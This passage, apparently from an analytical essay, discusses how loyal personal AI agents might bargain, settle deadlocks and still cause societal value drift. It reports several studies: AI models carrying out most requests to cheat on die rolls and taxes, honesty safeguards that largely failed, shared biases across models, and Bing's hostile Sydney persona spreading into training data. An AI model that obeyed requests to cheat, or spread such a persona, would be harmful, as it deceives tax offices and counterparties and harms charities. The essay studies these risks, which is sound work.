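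Inventing a large number would be just as misleading. If her agent said her price was £1 million, someone might pay it, and she would have sold something she never meant to sell. If it said she had no price, other agents might suspect a bluff, because anyone can claim that a matter is sacred to get a better deal. Krier says that agents can't put a price on "the non-negotiable", by which he means catastrophic dangers such as man-made pandemics, but many people would include much more ordinary things.

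Some people may dislike using payments to settle such matters. Another reader comments that much of the pricing Krier describes is already possible and that people hate it. A family might gladly let an ambulance use their drive for free but be insulted by an offer of £5.

When principals want incompatible things, even perfectly loyal agents can help them look for a compromise. Suppose a brother and sister disagree about their mother's funeral. His religion forbids cremation, and she promised their mother that she would scatter her ashes at sea. The agents could look for a letter or will that shows what the mother wanted most. They could also ask whether the sister would accept a burial at sea as keeping her promise, and whether the brother's religion would allow it. Making these suggestions privately might spare the siblings a quarrel in the week their mother died.

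If the answer to both questions is no, there is no compromise for better agents to find. More loyalty won't help either, since the agents are deadlocked because each refuses to give up what its principal cares about most. An agent could try to persuade its principal to give way, but then it would be using her trust to serve her brother. The honest course is for both agents to report the deadlock and, if their principals agree, find someone acceptable to both to decide. If they don't agree, the decision falls to whoever has the legal right to arrange the funeral.

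### Equal budgets

Agents could bargain with a separate currency to reduce the effect of unequal wealth. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes giving each user's agent the same starting amount to bid for shared resources, such as computing power and priority in a queue. An agent that gave up a hotel room its user only mildly wanted could receive currency from the agent that got the room, then spend it on something its user wanted more.

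The idea comes from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who imagined an auction in which everyone has equal purchasing power. The auction should pass an envy test, meaning that nobody would rather have someone else's purchases and leftover currency than their own. Equal purchasing power helps because anyone who wanted another person's purchases could have bid for them.

Suppose a town gave everyone 100 tokens a month to spend on local disputes. The factory's neighbour could put 80 towards quiet, and it would no longer matter that she had only £60 in the bank. The factory's owner would also have 100, and might want to save some for other disputes. But 200 workers whose wages depended on the machine could add their own tokens. If the rules stopped the workers from taking part, the neighbour might win without anyone counting the lost wages.

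Giving everyone the same number of tokens also doesn't make their lives equal. A man who uses a wheelchair might have to spend most of his tokens on lifts and parking before he could bid for quiet. Dworkin proposed handling disability through a kind of insurance, which would mean giving some people more tokens.

The tokens would also need to stay separate from ordinary money. If people could sell them, the fruit picker might sell hers to pay the rent, and richer people would buy extra influence. A ban on sales would be hard to enforce, since a developer could pay her £30 in cash to bid as he wanted. Tomašev and colleagues recognise that an agent currency would have to connect with existing markets somewhere, and suggest that people might oversee the exchanges.

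Even with equal budgets, more capable agents may bid more cleverly, and people without agents would need another way to take part. An equal division may also produce less total benefit than the best unequal one. These are good reasons to try equal budgets first on something limited, such as bookings for a community hall.

### Mediators

A mediator could collect both sides' limits in confidence and tell them only whether a deal was possible. Neither side would have to reveal its limit to the other, but their agents would still gain by exaggerating to the mediator, because the Myerson-Satterthwaite theorem covers every procedure, including one run by a perfectly trustworthy mediator.

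The theorem assumes that no outsider pays, so a mediator with money can do more. If the factory had the right to make noise, a council could add £40 to the neighbour's £60 and pay the factory to stay quiet for a night. The £150 of harm avoided would exceed the factory's £100 loss. But once residents knew that the council paid, their agents would understate what they could afford, and factories would have a reason to threaten more noise.

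Mediators could also influence which agents people use. Madmon and Tennenholtz, in *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare*, point out that each side may choose an agent that helps it against the other, leaving both worse off. They tested remedies using records of bargaining between 13 models, many of them now outdated. A platform that recommended pairs of models, and gave vouchers when both sides followed its advice, could raise their combined payoff by almost 30%. The vouchers would cost about 10% of the original payoff.

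Restricting both sides to Google's Gemini models raised the combined payoff by 11%, but only if the platform also excluded an old Gemini model. If the platform made the small mistake of leaving that model available, both sides could settle on it and do worse than with no mediator. A platform might also have a commercial reason to recommend its own models, which would make it a shadow principal for both sides.

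Madmon and Tennenholtz use a coin toss to settle a different kind of conflict. Suppose two companies' agents must use the same message format, but each company prefers a different one. Each company gains 5 if both agents use its preferred format, gains 3 if both use the other, and loses 2 if the formats differ. If a mediator picks a format at random, each company gains 4 on average, and neither gains by ignoring the result. Neighbours who want the same parking space could take turns for much the same reason. The brother and sister probably couldn't settle the funeral this way, because each might prefer a fight to the risk of losing.

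### Limits on what people can sell

The law can also forbid bargaining over some things. Suppose 2,000 votes would decide an election, and the fruit picker's agent could sell her vote for £50. Every seller might be glad to have the money, but for about £100,000 the buyer could choose the government for everyone, including people who had refused to sell. Limits can protect the sellers too. If workers could sign away their right to a safety guard on a machine, an employer could make that a condition of every job.

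The case for limits is less obvious when a sale seems to affect only the seller, but such sales can also affect other people. Suppose four people cost a health insurer £100, £200, £300 and £400 a year, and each pays the average, £250. The insurer's agent offers to charge people their expected cost if they share their eating habits and medical records. The first two accept and save money. The other two cost £350 on average, so the insurer raises their premium to that amount. The third person then shares her records to get her £300 price, and the last pays £400. He has kept his records private, but the insurer can infer his cost from his refusal. If the law stopped insurers from buying such information, he would keep his privacy, but the first two would pay more.

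Legislators would have to decide which deals to forbid, and people disagree about that. A ban on all night-time noise would stop a bakery from paying its only neighbour for permission to start at four in the morning, even if she wanted the money. But if the law allowed people to sell their right to clean air, those short of money would sell first. One compromise would be to set a minimum standard that nobody could sell, such as a safe limit on smoke, and let agents bargain over anything cleaner.

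Such limits bind the government only if someone can enforce them against it. Krier cites the economist Daron Acemoglu's point that people with political power can't credibly promise not to exploit it later, because nobody outside the state can hold them to a contract. Krier hopes public records of every deal and automated audits will give people in power more to lose by breaking promises. Suppose a town agreed to accept a state waste plant in return for ten yearly payments, and a new minister stopped paying in the third year. The residents' agents could prove within seconds that the state owed the money, but the residents would still need a court whose orders the minister obeyed.

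## Whether faithful agents prevent drift in the whole system

Even if courts enforced every bargain, the bargains might not produce a society that people want. Suppose everyone has a loyal agent, all the agents are equally capable, and people and governments mostly keep their promises. System-level value drift might still continue, even though everyone affected by a harmful trend would have an agent to object on their behalf.

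### The case that drift would stop

In the lending example, credit gradually moves towards people with tidy records, and the fruit picker stops getting offers. By herself she can't tell drift from bad luck. If lenders used to refuse 30% of applications from seasonal workers and now refuse 33%, someone who applies five times can expect 1.65 refusals instead of 1.5. But if the agents of 10,000 seasonal workers each reported one application, chance would typically move the overall refusal rate by about half a percentage point, so a rise of three points would be unmistakable.

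The agents could repeat this check every week. They could identify which part of the workers' records was causing the refusals, complain to the lenders and the regulator, and take their principals' business elsewhere, perhaps before the lenders had trained their next model. Objections would then reach the automated decision loop at machine speed. The lenders might welcome them, since they had been turning away people who pay their debts.

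The argument that faithful agents prevent drift is strong when the people harmed agree on what is wrong and someone can put it right. Yet Kulveit and colleagues warn that AI systems can collectively drift away from human interests while each one achieves its own local goals. With personal agents, each person might gain by going along with a trend that harms everyone, or all the agents might make the same mistake. People might also behave worse through an agent than they would in person, or the system might change what people want so that nobody objects.

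### Skipping human review

Suppose agents look for flats on behalf of tenants. A tenant can tell her agent to wait until she has read the lease, or let it sign at once. Agents that sign at once get the better flats. But tenants who read their leases notice unfair new clauses and complain about them, which protects other tenants too. The table shows what each choice is worth to one tenant:

| | Everyone else reviews | Nobody else reviews |
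|---|---|---|
| She reviews | 8 | 2 |
| She skips review | 10 | 4 |

She gains 2 by skipping review, whatever the others do, so an agent that pursues only her interests will advise it. If everyone takes that advice, everyone gets 4 instead of 8, even though no agent has been disloyal or made a mistake. With 1,001 tenants, each one who skips review gains 2 and lowers the others' payoffs by 0.006 each, or 6 in total. Kulveit and colleagues describe similar pressure on companies, which could fall behind their rivals if they kept strict human oversight of their AI systems.

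Agents might get their principals out of this trap by each promising to wait for review as long as 95% of the others did the same, and using attested hardware to prove they were keeping the promise. But every tenant would still prefer to be among the 5% who skipped. A penalty of 3 for skipping would change that, because a tenant who skipped while others reviewed would end up with 7, less than the 8 from reviewing. A law that kept every offer open for 24 hours might be simpler, since signing at once would no longer win a better flat. Agents could propose such a law and report landlords who broke it, but they couldn't impose it on people who hadn't agreed, so this remedy needs both agents and institutions.

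Greenblatt disagrees with *Gradual Disempowerment* about how serious such traps are. In an online discussion, he understood the paper to claim that people could lose their influence even if everyone had an aligned AI and kept control of their own assets, which he disputed. A co-author confirmed that even fully aligned representatives might not solve important collective problems in people's favour, but was uncertain and thought it depended on whether such problems get easier or harder when everyone becomes smarter together.

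The author imagines an arms race between small states that each have an AI diplomat. The diplomats might negotiate an end to the race, but they might also compete to be the first to make a threat they couldn't withdraw, so that the others had to give way. In another of the author's examples, monkeys live in a valuable forest beside a city and have humans to speak for them. They eventually have to sell the forest and then go broke paying rent. This example is less relevant here, because the monkeys have unequal access to advocates, and those advocates can't make money as freely as other humans. The arms race is more troubling because equally capable diplomats could still get stuck in it.

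Some experimental evidence comes from the collective-risk game, which researchers designed to model climate change. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) had AI models play it in groups of six. Each player starts with 40 units and pays 0, 2 or 4 units into a common pool in each of ten rounds. If the total reaches 120, everyone keeps what they have left. If it falls short, a catastrophe wipes out everyone's savings with a known probability. When that probability is 90%, players who each pay a fair share of 20 keep 20, whereas players who all pay nothing keep 4 on average. But within any one group, whoever pays least does best on average.

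The researchers tested one model from each of five companies. When every player in a group was a copy of the same model, four of the five models paid roughly their fair share at every risk level above zero. Mixed groups were more fragile. If five players pay 20 each and the sixth skips the last round, the pool reaches only 118 and everyone may lose everything.

Agents that cooperate may also lose customers to agents that don't. Huynh and colleagues simulated players who tended to copy whichever model earned more. When the whole population was a single group of six, the model that paid least replaced the others, and the group succeeded less often. In larger populations with randomly mixed groups, a model that paid exactly its fair share did best at moderate and high risk. If tenants compare their agents only with their neighbours' agents, they may choose the ones that take advantage of others.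 A consumer body that published results from many towns might make cooperative agents look better, though nobody has tested this with real customers.

### Errors that agents share

Suppose a million agents each estimate, on a scale from 0 to 100, how strongly their principals support a new motorway. If their errors are independent and have a standard deviation of 10, some agents will guess too high and others too low, and the errors will almost cancel out. The error in the average will have a standard deviation of only 10/√1,000,000, or 0.01. But if every agent also overestimates support by 2 points, the average will be about 2 points too high, and adding another million agents won't correct that error.

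More generally, the average of n estimates has an error of

b + e,

where b is the bias that all the agents share and e is random error with a standard deviation of σ/√n. Here σ is the standard deviation of each agent's own error. As n grows, e shrinks towards zero and b stays the same.

Even slightly correlated errors among the agents can cause trouble. In the motorway example, a correlation of 0.04 between any two agents' errors would typically put the average off by about 2 points, however many agents there were. If people's true average support was 49, an upward bias of 2 points would make it look like 51. Someone who checked only her own agent would hardly notice, because 2 points is small compared with its ordinary errors.

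Models from different companies seem to share some tendencies. In the experiments by Huynh and colleagues, four of the five models paid into the pool even when there was no risk of a catastrophe and the payments helped nobody. At a risk of 10%, players would have kept 36 units on average if they had all paid nothing, but the four models that paid about a fair share kept only about 20. In separate questions, several models correctly identified which strategy would earn more, yet they hardly changed what they paid.

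The original prompt partly explains this. It required the group to reach the target but didn't specify what each player was trying to achieve. More neutral wording made little difference, but most models paid less at zero risk once the prompt specified that only their own cash payoff mattered. The models therefore seem to assume a similar group goal when their own goal is unclear. Personal agents could have the same problem, since they often have to act without exact instructions.

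Models can share political leanings too. Fulay and colleagues found liberal leanings in models from both OpenAI and Anthropic. These results come from games and simulated votes, so they don't show how large a shared bias would be among agents trained on individual people. Agents built on different base models might share fewer errors, but models trained on much the same text could still have similar biases.

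A shared bias is at least easy to measure. Suppose a statistical office asked 2,500 randomly chosen people for their views on the motorway and compared the answers with their agents' estimates. Chance would typically move the average difference by only 0.2 points, so a bias of 2 would be obvious. The office could publish the bias, correct the total and ask developers to fix their models. Agents would have to allow the comparison, and people would have to answer without their agents' help. The agents couldn't replace the office, because agents with the same bias wouldn't detect it in each other's estimates.

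### How people behave through an agent

Having an agent may change what people are willing to do. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, tested this by paying people according to the die rolls they reported. A reported 1 earned one cent and a reported 6 earned six cents, so lying paid. Some participants reported ten rolls themselves, and others had a machine do it for them:

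| How people reported the rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Themselves | 95% |
| By giving the machine a rule for every number | about 75% |
| By choosing example data to train the machine | about 50% |
| By setting a dial between accuracy and profit | about 15% |

People cheated more when they could avoid saying exactly what the machine should do. Köbis and colleagues think being vague spares people the discomfort of seeing themselves as dishonest.

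In another experiment, people wrote instructions in ordinary language. They said that about a quarter of their instructions asked for some cheating, and they didn't ask machines to cheat significantly more often than they asked other humans. But according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, GPT-4 carried out 93% of fully dishonest requests, while human agents carried out 42%, even though they would have earned more by obeying.

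A version about tax gave similar results. Participants earned money from a small task and then reported their income, and 35% of the reported amount went to the Red Cross. The model carried out 61% of requests to cheat fully, compared with 26% for human agents. Participants said they strongly supported the Red Cross, so an agent that followed their instructions could still take money from a cause they valued.

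Loyal agents could produce drift in the following way. Suppose 100 people a year ask a human accountant to hide all their income, and 26 of the accountants agree. If agents make asking so easy that 500 people do it, and the agents obey 61% of the time, 305 people will hide their income instead of 26. Public services would lose money even if most of those people wanted good services and would never have filled in a false form themselves.

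A personal agent would usually take instructions in ordinary language, which might keep cheating closer to a quarter than to the 85% seen with the dial. But it is also supposed to work out what its principal wants without detailed instructions. If it knows she wants a bigger tax refund and finds a dishonest way to get one, she never has to ask it to lie. *The Proxy Agency Moral Shield*, an anonymous theoretical paper, argues that people may be especially slow to notice harm done by a highly personalised agent because its actions feel like their own. In its main example, an investor keeps approving a trading agent that profits at the expense of less informed traders. The paper predicts this effect but doesn't test it.

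Other experiments had more hopeful results. In *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma*, Fernández Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues (2022) had people play the collective-risk game with a 90% risk of catastrophe. When people played for themselves, eight of 12 groups reached the target. When everyone chose from a set of simple programs to play for them, 13 of 15 groups succeeded, and when everyone configured their own program, seven of eight did. Among groups of three people and three programs, 11 of 16 succeeded, about the same rate as people alone.

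With so few groups, chance could account for these differences. But the programs might plausibly help, because people had to choose a strategy before the game and couldn't abandon it when others paid too little. A personal agent that kept adjusting to its principal's wishes would lose this advantage unless she told it in advance to ignore a sudden change of mind.

A larger experiment had mixed results. In *Humans program artificial delegates to accurately solve collective-risk dilemmas but lack precision*, Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues (2025) put 460 people into groups of four, with a 50% risk of catastrophe. People who used programs paid in more rounds than people who played for themselves. But when players could choose among five amounts, 91% of the groups that played for themselves reached the target, and groups that used programs did so significantly less often. With three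 amounts, there was no significant difference.

That doesn't necessarily mean the programs served people badly. At a 50% risk, someone who pays nothing in a group that fails keeps 20 units on average, the same as someone who pays a fair share in a group that succeeds. But the programs made payoffs more unequal within groups in both experiments, and most people in the 2022 experiment said they would rather play for themselves next time.

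Delegation doesn't always make people treat each other worse. *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* reports that people facing a language model were about as generous whether another person had chosen to use it or it had taken over at random. But *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026) reviews studies in which people cooperated less with machines than with other people and were keen to exploit cooperative machines. If everyone dealt with each other through agents, people might forget that there was a person behind the agent they were exploiting.

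Köbis and colleagues tested safeguards meant to make AI agents refuse to cheat. General reminders about honesty had little effect on most of the models. An explicit ban on misreporting die rolls, added to the end of each user's request, worked best, but developers couldn't write such a ban for every kind of dishonesty. The four models tested are now old and newer ones may behave better, although GPT-4, the oldest of the four, was the easiest to restrain.

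Agents could also make people say what they want. Before leaving cash income off a tax return, an agent could ask its principal whether she wanted to hide it from the tax office. Answering would be more like writing an explicit rule, and people were much more honest when they wrote rules than when they used the dial. But an agent that asked awkward questions might lose customers. In another study by Köbis and colleagues, people who could choose an agent by its past reports preferred dishonest ones. A law would therefore have to require every agent to ask. It could also guarantee that people can do such tasks themselves, which 74% of participants preferred after trying both ways.

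### Where people's wishes come from

All these safeguards take people's wishes as the standard for judging the system. In *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement*, Kulveit objects that almost all purely economic remedies ignore where those wishes come from. Kulveit and colleagues discuss this objection more fully in their paper. People's wants depend heavily on their culture. For example, the modern Western idea that individuality and freedom are central to a good life would have made little sense in many earlier societies.

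An agent can change its user by flattering her, but culture could also shift without any agent trying to influence the person it serves. Agents summarise the news, recommend films and help people write, and some of what they write becomes training data for later models. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile character that Microsoft's Bing chatbot adopted in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about them, and the text became training data. A few lines of prompting could then produce similar behaviour in models from other companies. The harm was small, but the episode shows how a pattern of behaviour can spread through people and models without anyone planning it.

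A simple calculation shows how this kind of feedback could add up. Let Pₜ be people's average view on some question in year t, on a scale from 0 to 100, and let Mₜ be the view that AI models express. Suppose each person moves a tenth of the way towards the models' view every year. The average then changes as follows:

Pₜ₊₁ = Pₜ + 0.1(Mₜ − Pₜ).

If developers retrain the models every year on what people think, and the models always end up 2 points above the average, people's views rise by 0.2 points a year, or 10 points over 50 years. A statistical office that compared agents with people each year would find the same 2-point bias every time and might never notice the larger change in people's views. If developers never retrained the models, people's views would move by at most 2 points in total, but the models would become increasingly out of date.

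People would also become more alike. Everyone in this example moves towards the same view, so the differences between them would shrink to about a third of their original size within ten years. Han and colleagues similarly warn that algorithms may keep reinforcing the same traits and make culture more uniform. Agents that voted for their principals would accurately report the growing agreement, which might look like a success.

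The numbers in this calculation are invented, and real people also learn from their families, their work and each other, which could counter the drift or preserve differences between people. The calculation shows only that a small, steady bias can have a large effect when models and people keep learning from each other.

*Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (2026) describes another way values could change. In its model, AI changes which actions are possible and which preferences benefit the people who hold them. Some preferences therefore become more common in the population over time, even though AI doesn't alter anyone's preferences during an interaction. For example, if agents made every business deal safe, a reputation for honesty would no longer win a trader more customers, and parents might put less effort into teaching honesty. Later generations might then value honesty less,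 even though each agent had protected its principal.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that the need for human participation used to limit how harmful a culture could become. A custom or ideology that badly damaged its followers tended to disappear when their community lost out to others. AI systems could keep such an ideology going without many human followers and develop persuasive new versions of it faster than people learned to resist them. However, communities have kept cruel customs for centuries, so the old limit was never very reliable.

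Culture has always shaped people's values, and such change is often good. This exposes a weakness in defining drift as a gap between what a system promotes and what people want, because the gap disappears once people want whatever the system promotes. That could happen because a society's institutions had improved or because its people had stopped imagining alternatives. An agent that perfectly represented its principal's current wishes couldn't tell which had happened.

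A better test is whether people would endorse the change on reflection. Agents could help by recording what they had shown their principals, finding good arguments from other cultures and putting people with unusual views in touch with each other. This would give people an advantage over earlier generations, who had little chance of tracing where their opinions came from. But people would have to want such help, and in a culture that had lost interest in outside views, few would ask for it.

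Institutions would therefore have to help prevent drift, but they carry their own risks. Kulveit and colleagues point out that if a state protects its citizens from harmful AI-made culture, it gains more power over how they understand the world. It would be safer for an independent body to measure and publish cultural changes, and leave people to argue about whether they were good. It could compare the views of volunteers who chose not to use agents with everyone else's. This would miss part of the agents' effect, because the volunteers would still live in a culture that agents had influenced. The same body could preserve old models, so that someone in 2060 could ask a model from 2026 about marriage or work and see which answers had come to seem strange.
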